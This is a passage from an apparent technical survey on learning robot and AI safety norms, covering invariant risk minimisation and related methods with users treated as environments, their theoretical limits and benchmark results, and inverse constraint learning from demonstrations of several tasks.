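### Two predictors under four objectives

The simplified task shows how much the choice of objective matters. The table compares the scores of the colour predictor (0.7 times the colour) and the shape predictor (0.5 times the shape) in the two training environments only. Lower scores are better, and both penalty weights are 100.

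| Objective | Colour | Shape | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: sum of the risks | 0.325 + 0.185 = 0.51 | 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75 | Colour |
| Group DRO: largest risk | 0.325 | 0.375 | Colour |
| V-REx: sum plus 100 × variance | 0.51 + 0.49 = 1.00 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | Shape |
| IRMv1: sum plus 100 × squared slopes | 0.51 + 0.98 = 1.49 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | Shape |

Group DRO picks colour because colour has a lower risk than shape even in the environment where colour does worst. Group DRO also scored only 22.3% on the Coloured MNIST test in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. It would switch to shape if colour disagreed with the label 30% of the time in colour's worst environment, instead of 20%. The best compromise using colour would then be 0.6 times the colour, with risks of 0.44 and 0.20. Its total risk would still be lower than shape's, but its largest risk would be higher.

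The penalties work only if their weights exceed about 49 for V-REx and about 24 for IRMv1. Below those weights, the training objective still favours the colour predictor. Nothing in the two training environments identifies the right weight, because the colour predictor is more accurate in both.

### Users as environments

To apply these methods to safety norms, a developer treats each user, or each group of similar users, as an environment. The input is a state and an action, or a prompt and a response, and the outcome is whether the user judges it unacceptable. Arjovsky and colleagues suggested something close to this when they proposed treating groups of people as environments to make predictions fairer. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, states its requirement as a conditional independence. Once the features are known, learning which environment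 an example came from reveals nothing more about the outcome. For safety norms this becomes:

P(unacceptable | φ(s,a) = h, user i) = P(unacceptable | φ(s,a) = h, user j)

The equation must hold for every pair of users i and j, and for every feature value h that appears in both users' data. For a language model, the prompt and response replace s and a. If φ records only whether a plate broke, the three kitchen users must object at the same rate as one another to clips with a breakage, and likewise to clips without one.

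The requirement also applies to clips in which no plate breaks, which is easy to overlook. Suppose all three users object to 95% of the clips in which a plate breaks. Among the clips with no breakage, the user who wants food served objects to 40%, mostly because the food never arrived, while the user who wants the floor swept objects to 10%. Breakage fails the condition even though everyone agrees about plates, because the users' objections also reflect their private goals. The developer would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether the robot did something it must not do on any job, and hope that people answer that question rather than judge the clips by their own goals.

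The condition also requires users to have the same tolerance. If three users carry plates in stacks of two, four and six, and each calls any taller stack unacceptable, the first two will object to a stack of five and the third will not. Stack height then fails the condition, so IRM would tend to discard it, even though a sensible safety rule needs it. Asking users which of two stacks is riskier would avoid the problem, because all three would give the same answer.

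Careless users can also cause problems, depending on the method and the kind of label. If people give numerical ratings and one user's ratings scatter widely around the same averages as everyone else's, the IRM condition still holds, but V-REx would push the users' risks toward equality. With yes-or-no labels, carelessness causes problems for both methods, because a user who presses the wrong button 20% of the time calls only 80% of clear violations unacceptable, while a careful user calls all of them unacceptable.

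A deeper difference from the original setting is that when the outcome is a person's judgement, replacing one user with another replaces the process that produces the outcome. Peters and colleagues assumed that nothing interferes with the outcome itself. A radio in the kitchen meets that assumption because it doesn't break plates. A change of user meets it only if the two users judge alike, so using an invariance method here presupposes that users share the norm. The method can pick out features on which users agree, but it can't make up for a lack of agreement. Lopez-Paz accepts that normative questions may have no single objective core and points to methods that preserve the variety of views.

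Users also need to differ enough. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, name insufficient diversity among training environments as one reason why a recent variant of IRM can fail in new ones. If every user in the data lives in a flat with thin walls, for example, their shared dislike of noise will pass the invariance test. Lopez-Paz warns against time slices in a related setting, continual learning, because the learner would discard patterns that are new and real. If user data were also split by date to add variety, a norm that people adopted last year would look unstable, and the learner would discard it.

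### New users and new goals

Researchers designed IRM to keep risk low in the worst environment that could arise, including environments absent from the training data. Here, a new environment means a new user. Krueger and colleagues state that in such problems the measure of error is the same everywhere and only the distribution of the data changes. A new user who watches similar clips and answers the same question fits that description, but the proposal has to carry the learned criterion to a new goal.

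*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) adapts invariant risk minimization (IRM) to reinforcement learning by looking for features on which one policy is optimal in every training environment. In one task, a robot had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and was then tested with keys of another colour, such as grey. The method assumes that the best actions are the same in every training environment, which holds here because a key's colour doesn't change what the robot should do. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) applies the same idea to learning from demonstrations, replacing a classifier's error with an imitator's.

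Users with different goals violate that requirement. A robot holding a clean plate should take it to the table for one user and to the cupboard for another. No single policy is best for both unless the features include the goal, in which case the robot learns a policy for each old goal but nothing about a new one. The mapping therefore has to predict judgements of what is unacceptable, not the users' actions.

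That choice only narrows the gap. If a new goal changes only which states and actions occur, and people judge each of them as before, the condition above can still hold. But IRM then has little to add, because the relation between the full input and the outcome is already the same everywhere. Krueger and colleagues note that in such cases, methods that promote only invariant prediction have no expected advantage over ordinary training. IRM can help when some features predict one user's objections but not another's, and those features may reflect either the person or the job.

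If each user does only one job, the data can't separate the effect of the user from the effect of the job. A developer could have each of the three kitchen users judge clips from all three jobs, and treat each of the nine user-job pairs as an environment. A feature that passed in all nine would be stable across these people and these jobs. But if the fourth job involved thin porcelain, which none of the nine environments contained, the condition wouldn't constrain how the predictor handles porcelain.

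## What do invariance methods guarantee, and why do they fail?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has been proven to discard spurious features only for linear models trained on enough suitably different environments. In some cases outside those conditions, IRM does no better than ordinary training, and in others it does worse. If each user is treated as an environment, the proof requires data from enough users who differ in suitable ways.

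### How many users are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved the main positive result for a simple model of the data. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two sets of features. The invariant features relate to the label the same way in every environment, while the spurious features relate to it differently in each. All the features vary around their averages with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The learner sees a linear mixture of the features, knows which environment each example came from, and has unlimited data.

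Let E be the number of training environments and s the number of spurious dimensions, meaning the independent ways in which the spurious features can vary. The theorem has two parts:

- If E > s, every linear set of features that meets IRM's requirement ignores the spurious features, unless the environments happen to line up by coincidence.
- If E ≤ s and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some features meet the requirement while keeping s + 1 − E spurious dimensions. They also predict the training data better than the invariant features alone, so IRM's own objective favours them.

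The count comes from simple algebra. Suppose two users label clips of the kitchen robot by whether they object, and the spurious features are a clip's loudness and length, each measured from a midpoint. The clips the first user objects to average 3 for loudness and 1 for length, and the clips that user accepts average −3 and −1. For the second user, the averages are 1 and 2 for objections, and −1 and −2 otherwise. Neither feature passes IRM's test alone, because each is more informative for one user than for the other. But loudness plus twice the length averages 5 for the clips each user objects to (3 + 2 and 1 + 4) and −5 for the clips each accepts. If the scatter is also the same, the best weight on this combined score is the same for both users, so the score passes even though it has nothing to do with plates.

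A third user with averages of 2 and 1 would show that the score is spurious, because their score is 4 rather than 5, but one with averages of 2 and 1.5 would not, because their score is also 5. In general, a spurious combination has s adjustable numbers, and each environment adds one equation that it must satisfy. Ruling out every such combination therefore takes s + 1 environments, each different in a new way.

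The surviving combination can be the best predictor available. If loudness and length vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the combined score predicts these two users' objections correctly 98.7% of the time. A measure of breakage that was right 93% of the time would be less accurate. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that whenever E ≤ s and the spurious features are informative enough, a predictor that uses only spurious features passes the test and makes fewer training errors than the best invariant one. For a new user with the averages reversed, who objects to quiet, short clips, the combined score would be wrong 98.7% of the time.

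With 500 spurious dimensions, a developer would need at least 501 suitably different users. If there were only a hundred, the model could still use 401 of those dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate that the theorem Arjovsky and colleagues published with IRM would require more than 550 environments for 500 spurious dimensions and 10 invariant ones. Nobody knows how many spurious dimensions a video clip or a conversation has, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more of them than there are environments.

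### Different users matter more than extra users

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, dropped the assumption of unlimited data. In a similar linear model with k invariant dimensions, they found a critical number of examples per environment:

n* is proportional to k·s / (E·γ²)

Here γ measures how much the relationship between spurious features and the label differs across environments. If it doesn't differ (γ = 0), no amount of data is enough to find the invariant features reliably. Otherwise, no method can reliably find them with fewer than n*/2 examples per environment, while with more than 2n* the error shrinks as data accumulate.

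Multiplying both sides by E gives the total number of examples, and E drops out. Recruiting twice as many similar users therefore halves the work for each but leaves the total unchanged. Finding users who differ twice as much cuts the total to a quarter. The formula assumes the environments vary in every spurious direction, which again takes at least s + 1 of them. Zhou and colleagues show that this many are enough but not always necessary. In their simulations, the task was to pick out 4 invariant features among 20 using only four environments. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of features picked correctly from 20% to 100%. This task was easier than the general one because each feature was either wholly invariant or wholly spurious, so there were no mixtures to search.

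Their image experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. On the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, ordinary training's accuracy on the worst group rose from 68% to 84% when Zhou and colleagues moved from "low diversity" to "high diversity" data. Switching to IRM on the low-diversity data raised it only to 74%. However, their high-diversity version also removed a bias that all the environments had shared, which made the spurious feature less useful for prediction. On Coloured MNIST, IRM beat ordinary training by 7 points on the worst group even with γ = 0, where the environments did not differ, so differences between environments can't explain that gain.

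Even when the data are sufficient to identify the invariant direction, finding it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues constructed problems in which exhaustive search finds this direction from a modest amount of data, but no fast algorithm can if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as much data as exhaustive search. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and they list several kinds of structure that make the problem easy, such as an invariant part that involves only a few features.

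### Invariant only on familiar data

For nonlinear models such as neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a much more damaging result. They constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features in regions around the training environments, where almost all the training examples lie. Everywhere else it uses all the features, as an ordinarily trained model would. Only examples outside these regions add to the IRM penalty, and they become exponentially rarer as spurious dimensions are added. With 500 dimensions and regions of moderate size, at most about one training example in six million falls outside.

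In a new environment far enough from all the training ones, nearly every example falls outside the regions they cover, and the predictor behaves like one produced by ordinary training. If the relation between the spurious features and the label has also reversed strongly enough, it can be wrong about 97.5% of the time. A robot with such a predictor might judge its actions by breakages in kitchens like those of its training users, but by noise in a workshop. Training environments that cover the whole range of later ones would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should then work about as well as IRM.

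The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, not that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the features memorise where each training environment lies. They also cite a study of how much data IRM needs. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that IRM can beat ordinary training only when the environments overlap substantially. A developer can arrange this overlap by showing every user the same clips, much as the DICES researchers showed every rater the same conversations. That helps with new users who judge familiar clips, but not with a new job, whose clips may lie outside the regions covered by any user's training data.

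Kamath and colleagues also describe a favourable case, in which there are finitely many possible inputs and a single smooth (analytic) formula with adjustable settings generates every environment. Then whatever is exactly invariant across almost any two environments is invariant across all of them. The simplified form of Coloured MNIST fits this case, because its environments differ only in how often colour and label disagree. If the formula is merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the pattern can change outside the range they cover. No known formula of either kind describes how users differ, so the result offers little reassurance about them.

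### Errors that cancel out

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would help, and Kamath and colleagues found that a predictor can pass this check without being invariant. They changed the rates in the simplified Coloured MNIST task so that shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases everywhere, while colour disagrees in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. This makes shape the better guide even in training. The table gives the average error, measured as before, of the predictor each method selects with unlimited data.

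| Method | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both point to +1, and 0.29 when shape points to +1 but colour doesn't. In the second training environment, the true average labels in these cases are 0.93 and 0.50, so the predictor is 0.03 too high when the cues agree and 0.21 too low when they conflict. Agreement is more common and the predictions there are larger, so the two errors cancel exactly in the slope. They also cancel in the first environment. Exact IRM would reject this predictor, because the average label when it outputs 0.29 differs between environments.

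Kamath and colleagues show that adding any number of training environments doesn't change this failure if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each one. Increasing the penalty makes the predictor rely more on colour. The failure was milder with real images, where IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test error.

Exact IRM can also go wrong. In another of their examples, two features are truly invariant, but one varies more in some environments than in others and is more useful where it varies more. IRM picks this feature if it is the more useful one in the training environments. In new environments its error can rise from below 0.47 to almost 0.50, which is no better than always predicting 0, while the other feature's error stays at 0.47 everywhere.

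Sampling error is a separate problem. Kamath and colleagues shifted the disagreement rates in three environments by half a percentage point or less, as a finite sample might, and then only the predictor that always answers 0 satisfied a strict form of the IRMv1 requirement. Any usable version has to tolerate small violations. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues analysed one that does and worked out how much data it needs to come close to the result with unlimited data.

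### Fitting the training data too well

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) gives one reason why IRMv1 fails in large networks. It proves that if a predictor's total training error is at most δ, the squared slope that IRMv1 penalizes is at most 2Lδ in every environment, where L limits how quickly the slope can change. This is because a curve that never drops below zero and bends only gently can't be steep when it is close to zero. With L = 1 and a total error of 0.001, for example, the squared slope can't exceed 0.002. A network large enough to fit its training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses.

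Their repair squares the slope for each example before averaging, so positive and negative slopes no longer cancel. It also lets them consider hypothetical environments that are more extreme, as risk extrapolation does. If the new penalty is 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in another, weights of −1 and 2 give 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6, the penalty for a hypothetical third environment further along the same line. Yoshida and Slavakis report that the repaired method was more accurate than other IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets.

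However, the repair can't help if the network fits the training data perfectly. With squared error, the loss has zero slope on any example the network predicts exactly, so the new penalty is also zero. V-REx has the same problem, since risks that are all zero have no variance. Any penalty based only on training predictions is the same for two networks that both reproduce every training label, even if one relies on breakages and the other on noise. Which one training produces then depends on other factors, such as the network's design or the order in which it learns features. This is a practical concern for user data, because a large model can easily memorise a few dozen ratings per person.

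### The record on benchmarks

Doubts about invariance methods spread in 2020, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They introduced DomainBed, a collection of image-classification tests in which a model trains on some kinds of picture and is tested on another. One of its datasets, PACS, has four kinds of picture, namely photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They found that ordinary training, with modern networks and data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), did as well as the best specialised methods.

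The gap has persisted in later comparisons. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies over five DomainBed datasets of 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.6% for IRM and 61.9% for V-REx. These margins are small, and most of IRM's shortfall comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% against 40.9% for ordinary training. Averaging a network's weights over the course of training, a method called SWAD, raised the average accuracy of ordinary training to 66.9%. Adding IRM to SWAD lowered it to 65.4%.

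IRM looked promising early on partly because of how researchers chose its settings. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues took test accuracy into account when tuning IRM, which gave it an advantage. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the original Coloured MNIST experiment with squared error and chose the settings using only the training environments, the selected IRMv1 network did notably worse in the test than always predicting 0. A developer who wants a safety criterion for a task that nobody has demonstrated has no test data for that task, so they would realistically have to choose settings using only the training environments too.

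Defenders of invariance methods can answer that DomainBed tests the wrong kind of change. In Coloured MNIST and the waterbird photographs, one simple feature is strongly misleading and its reliability varies. Zhou and colleagues observe that methods for removing spurious features tend to do well there, while the shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features at once. But *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises the simpler tests, objecting that the common benchmarks contain few spurious correlations and narrow tasks, and rely on researchers already knowing which groups and features matter. The best general-purpose vision-language model it tested on a broader range of spurious correlations scored 37.9%.

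Differences between users could resemble the differences between environments in either kind of benchmark. A user who hates noise and one who doesn't mind it are like the two training environments in Coloured MNIST. But a user's wish to have food served may affect their objections through dozens of small details of a clip, which is closer to DomainBed. These image benchmarks don't include people's judgements of what is unacceptable, so they can't show which comparison is right.

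### Discarding too much

Vuong and colleagues attribute the poor results to methods that discard information they need. They assume that one predictor is the best possible in every environment, and ask what a learner must do to find it. Two conditions are necessary. The predictor has to be optimal in every training environment, and its features have to retain everything the input reveals about the invariant features. Neither is sufficient, even together. To guarantee success, a learner has to be optimal in training and also meet one of three further conditions:

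- its features contain only invariant information;
- the training environments cover every combination of invariant and spurious features;
- the learner stays optimal on every altered copy of the data that changes only the spurious features.

Most methods aim at one of these three conditions, which nobody can verify from a few environments. In doing so, they may break a necessary condition. For example, V-REx can make a predictor worse than optimal in one environment to equalise the risks across environments. Vuong and colleagues say that IRM breaks neither necessary condition but gains little over ordinary training when there are few environments.

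The clearest example of discarding too much is the information bottleneck, which Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) added to IRM in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. It penalises features for how much information they keep about the input. The penalty is meant for cases where the invariant features already contain all the useful information about the label. IRM's requirement alone gives little protection in those cases because adding a redundant spurious feature doesn't violate it, but the penalty would remove that feature.

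Compression can also remove the feature that should be kept. If every broken plate in the training clips comes with a crash, a learner needs only one of the two, and it may drop the broken plate if the crash is simpler to encode. When Vuong and colleagues trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1% as they raised the bottleneck penalty from 1 to the default of 100. Accuracy on photographs, which have more detail than sketches, hardly changed.

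Their own method aligns the features of different environments only among examples for which the model makes similar predictions. It averaged 64.6% on the five datasets, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training. On the VLCS dataset, it scored 76.4% and IRM scored 78.5%, which contradicts the paper's claim that the method beat every baseline on every dataset.

The assumption of a single best predictor also limits the explanation. In Coloured MNIST, colour improves predictions in both training environments, so the shape-only predictor that still works at test time is not optimal in either. A learner that enforced the first necessary condition would keep using colour. Users' private goals could have the same effect, because a model can usually predict a person's objections better if it has information about what that person wanted.

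### Shrinking a shortcut or removing it

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, asked what happens to a spurious feature as the penalty grows. They borrowed Landau theory, which physicists use to describe abrupt changes such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated. In their simplest model, with a single feature, they derived an exact formula for how heavily the trained predictor relies on it:

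reliance = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂g))) / (m + λ₄g)

Here, a is how well the feature predicts the label, g is how much the feature varies between environments, and m describes the shape of the ordinary error. Weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps a network's weights small, has strength μ. The two kinds of invariance penalty have strengths λ₂ and λ₄.

The first kind of penalty can remove a feature completely, while the second only shrinks it. Suppose a = 0.5, μ = 0.1, m = 1 and g = 1 for a shortcut such as noise. Without any penalty, reliance on the shortcut is 0.4. Under the first penalty, it reaches exactly zero at λ₂ = 2.4. Under the second, it is 0.12 at λ₄ = 2.4 and still 0.004 at λ₄ = 100. Reliance on a stable feature that predicts equally well but has g = 0.05 reaches zero only at λ₂ = 48, so any λ₂ between 2.4 and 48 removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature.

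V-REx belongs to the second kind, so a robot trained with it would keep some aversion to noise at any finite penalty. IRM behaves like V-REx at first, but as the penalty grows, its higher-order terms can make reliance on the shortcut rise again or drop suddenly. With Group DRO, this reliance falls at first and may then level off above zero. Several methods that match the statistics of features across environments can remove a shortcut entirely. Wang and colleagues saw these patterns in both the simple model and small neural networks, although the exact formula applies only to the simple model. With 256 examples per environment instead of 8,192, the penalties began to damage stable features sooner.

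The developer still has to know g. Wang and colleagues state that a finite set of training environments can't determine g uniquely without further assumptions about structure or causes.

### Bounding the worst case

If the data can't supply those assumptions, a developer can state them and calculate what follows. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) starts from a diagram that shows which variables cause which and marks the causal mechanisms that may differ in a new environment. Its algorithm searches all the causal models that fit both the diagram and the training data for the one in which a given predictor makes the most errors. With enough data, the result is the tightest upper bound on the predictor's error that the assumptions allow.

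On Coloured MNIST, they assumed only that the link between label and colour might change. The worst-case error was 95% for ordinary training, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, and a model trained on grey images would be wrong 25% of the time. Their second algorithm repeatedly generates the worst environment for the current predictor and retrains on all the environments generated so far. Its worst-case error was about 25%, but it had the diagram, which IRM and the other methods did not.

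Causes aren't always the best features to use. In one example, a predictor based on the direct causes of the outcome was wrong 20% of the time in every environment. One based on a consequence of the outcome was wrong only 3% to 5% of the time, because the mechanism producing that consequence never changed. In a kitchen, shards on the floor may be a better sign of a broken plate than the height of the stack that fell.

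For safety norms, the diagram would have to mark which parts of a person's judgement can change with the person or the job. A developer might assume that breakages lead to objections in the same way for everyone, but that only some people mind noise. If that assumption holds, the bound would show how badly a learned criterion could fail, but Jalaldoust and colleagues' method can't test the assumption.

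### Conditions for a set of users

The table lists what a developer would need before trusting an invariance method to learn a safety norm from users. The first six conditions concern the people and cases in the data, and the last three concern training.

| Condition | Why it matters | Would human users meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| New users judge by the same features as the training users | Kamath and colleagues: nothing carries over to arbitrary new environments | Only if they share the norm and answer a narrow question about it |
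| Users outnumber the spurious dimensions, and each differs in a new way | Rosenfeld and colleagues: otherwise linear IRM keeps spurious features | Unlikely for video or conversation |
| Spurious features relate differently to different users' objections | Zhou and colleagues: without variation, no amount of data is enough | Partly, since some cues will predict everyone's objections |
| Users judge overlapping sets of cases | Ahuja, Wang and colleagues: IRM has no advantage without overlap | Yes, if the developer shows them the same clips |
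| The cases include every relevant value of the invariant features | Vuong and colleagues: their guarantees assume this coverage | Yes for common accidents, no for rare ones or new materials |
| The training environments resemble those met in use | Rosenfeld and colleagues: a nonlinear predictor can be invariant only on familiar data | Often for new users, rarely for new jobs |
| Each user supplies enough judgements | Zhou and colleagues: below a threshold, every method fails | Doubtful if users differ only slightly |
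| The model doesn't fit the training labels perfectly | Yoshida and Slavakis: the IRMv1 penalty vanishes | The developer can control this, but large models make it harder |
| The developer can choose the penalty without test data | Kamath and colleagues: choosing from training data alone picked a poor model | Yes for new users, if some are held back; harder for new jobs |

A developer can make a safety predictor more likely to work on new jobs by recruiting users who differ widely, giving them the same clips, and holding back some of the data for testing. Holding back a whole job would be more informative than holding back a few users. For example, the developer could train the predictor on judgements about serving food and clearing the table, then test it on sweeping the floor. If it failed there, the developer could not trust it with other new jobs, such as shopping.

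## Can shared constraints be learned from demonstrations of different tasks?

Inverse constraint learning (ICL) learns safety norms from experts' demonstrations, whereas invariance methods learn them from people's judgements of what is unacceptable. ICL infers constraints from rewarding behaviour that the experts could have chosen but avoided. In simulations, it has recovered simple speed and position limits almost exactly and the walls of a maze approximately. The developer has to know either what the experts wanted or which features of their behaviour are relevant to safety.

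### The shortcuts nobody took

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Find a behaviour that earns more reward on the task than the expert's did.
2. List the parts of it that appear in no demonstration. If the expert was trying to earn as much as the rules allowed, at least one of those parts must be forbidden.
3. Forbid one or more of them, search again for the best behaviour under the new rule, and repeat until nothing permitted beats the expert.

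Suppose the user who wants food served carries plates two at a time and walks around the kitchen island. The robot's planner finds that it would be faster to lift a stack of ten, cut behind the cooker and push the door open with an elbow. The user did none of these, so the robot can infer only that at least one is off limits. Then the user clearing the table cuts behind the cooker, and the user sweeping the floor pushes the door open with an elbow. The robot can now infer that lifting a stack of ten plates is off limits.

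Chou and colleagues automated this kind of elimination. Their method samples trajectories that score better on the task objective than the demonstrator's, then uses an integer program to label states safe or unsafe, consistent with both the demonstrations and the rejected trajectories. The method is guaranteed to identify only a subset of the true constraint. In the kitchen example, the ban on tall stacks would be certain after three jobs but not after one.

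### Why one task makes a robot too cautious

A learner that sees demonstrations of only one task can explain the expert's behaviour by banning everything the expert did not do. Kim and colleagues attribute this failure to how robots explore. Most training methods make a robot try a wide range of actions during practice, including many harmless ones that the expert had no use for.

Suppose that in 100 practice runs at serving food, the robot lifts a tall stack 40 times and opens the plate cupboard 3 times, while the demonstrator does neither. The learner picks the rule that best separates the robot's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Banning tall stacks scores 40 and banning both actions scores 43, so it bans both. The robot can then serve food well, but it can't put the shopping away because it can't open the cupboard.

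Data from another job can correct this. A user who lays the table has to open the cupboard, so the rules that user obeyed can't forbid opening it. Tall stacks stay banned because nobody lifted one on any job. But anything else that the robot tried and no demonstrator needed to do, such as moving the kettle, also stays banned. Adding more jobs lifts these bans only for actions that the demonstrators perform.

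Some methods try to reduce over-caution without more tasks by preferring the smallest constraint that explains the data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes several that penalize the learner for each state or action it forbids. In the kitchen, a penalty of 5 per ban would remove the ban on the cupboard, which was worth only 3, and keep the ban on stacks. However, if the robot had also left a knife on the edge of the table 3 times, the same penalty would permit that too. Preferring small constraints can therefore make the learner too permissive, whereas a demonstration of someone opening the cupboard gives it new information about what is allowed.

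### A game between policies and constraints

Kim and colleagues turned the procedure into a game. A policy player looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows, and a constraint player looks for the constraint that makes this behaviour look worst beside the expert's. Write J(π,f) for the expected total of f under policy π. With K tasks, the game is:

maximise over c, minimise over π_1…π_K, maximise over λ_1…λ_K > 0:

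the sum over k of { J(π_Ek, r_k − λ_k·c) − J(π_k, r_k − λ_k·c) }

Here r_k is the known reward for task k, π_Ek is the expert's policy on that task and π_k is the robot's. Each task has its own weight λ_k on the cost, but all tasks share one constraint c. The algorithm plays the game in rounds:

1. Discard every candidate constraint that any of the experts violates.
2. For each task, train the policy with the highest reward that satisfies the current constraint.
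3. Pick the remaining candidate that charges all the policies trained so far the most, relative to the experts, added up over the tasks.
4. Go back to step 2. After the last round, keep the constraint that performs best on validation data.

The separate weights matter when the rule tolerates a little risk. Suppose the users' rule allows one tall stack in every ten trips, and each tall stack saves time worth 1 point on one job and 5 points on another. The best permitted behaviour on both jobs is to use a tall stack on exactly one trip in ten. No single penalty can produce this on both jobs. With a penalty of 3 per stack, for example, the robot never uses a tall stack on the first job and always uses one on the second. With weights of 1 and 5, the penalty cancels the gain on each job, so the limit can determine how often the robot uses a tall stack. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved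 in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that methods which learn one shared penalty can fail. Kim and colleagues point out that this result doesn't apply to their method because it scales the constraint separately for each task.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that some constraint found during the game yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's true safety cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄·T. Here T is the number of steps in a run, and ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret, which measures how far its choices fell short of the best fixed choice in hindsight. With 1,000 steps and a regret of 0.001, the robot would incur at most one extra unit of cost. Regret shrinks with more rounds. Both guarantees are relative to the expert, so a robot that learns from a clumsy expert may be equally clumsy.

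Guarantees about tasks outside the data require much more. Kim and colleagues show that identifying the constraint completely requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state–action pairs, and each expert must be optimal and limited by the constraint. A toy kitchen with 100 squares and four possible moves from each would require 400 policies. They call this too strong a goal, since a robot needs to know the constraint only where pursuing its rewards would lead it.

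Their weaker result assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It promises a policy about as safe and rewarding as the experts' on average, given a number of tasks on the order of:

K = log(|F| / p) · (2T)² / ε²

|F| is the number of candidate constraints, p is the acceptable chance of failure and ε is the error in the estimated cost. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 per step. With 1,000 candidates, a 5% chance of failure and an error of a tenth of the maximum cost, the inequality in their proof gives about 2,100 tasks. That many are enough but may not be necessary. An average over tasks can also hide one task on which the robot does badly, and the analysis ignores errors from having only a few demonstrations of each task.

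### Limits recovered and walls approximated

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, which earns reward for moving in one direction. In one task the hidden constraint was a speed limit, and in the other it was a line on the ground that the robot had to stay behind. The experts were policies trained under the true constraint, and the method learned from 20 runs by each expert. The table compares the learned policies with the experts, averaged over three repetitions. A lower safety cost is better.

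| Hidden constraint | Method | Error in the learned constraint | Reward minus expert's | Safety cost minus expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Kim and colleagues, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Line | Kim and colleagues, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Line | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Kim and colleagues, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | Kim and colleagues, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
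| Speed | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

By round 10 the method had found both constraints almost exactly, although the ant still broke the speed limit slightly more than the expert did. Kim and colleagues made the problem much easier by giving the learner only the ant's speed in one task and only its position in the other, and by restricting it to linear constraints, so it only had to find where the limit lay.

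The table's comparison with Chou and colleagues' method is weak evidence of how the original performs on the shorter problems it was built for. Runs lasted more than 1,000 steps, too long for the original way of sampling trajectories, so Kim and colleagues replaced the sampling with a search over policies and the integer program with a regression.

When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions, the learner no longer recovered the true constraint exactly. It still found policies that earned more reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe. A wrong constraint can therefore produce the right behaviour on the task it was learned from, so good behaviour on that task gives little assurance that the constraint will work on a task with a different reward.

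The multi-task experiment put the ant in a maze whose walls it could walk through, at a safety cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal square on the far side and two possible starting points. Experts demonstrated all ten, and a neural network learned a single constraint from the pooled data. After one round, the ant's policies matched the experts' reward and safety cost across the tasks. With more rounds, the network approximately recovered the walls, although the ant never practised in the true maze.

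A network trained on one task marked walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking the average or maximum of their outputs did not work either. If only two of the ten experts cross a square, eight networks may mark it as wall, making the average 0.8. In pooled data, the two crossings count directly as evidence that the square is open. Kim and colleagues didn't report taking the minimum, which would mark a square as wall only when all ten networks did and so would be closer to the elimination in the kitchen.

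The experiment used the same ten goals for learning and testing. It shows that one constraint can account for all ten sets of demonstrations at once, which data from a single task could not achieve, but it does not test the robot on a new goal.

### Mixing safe behaviours

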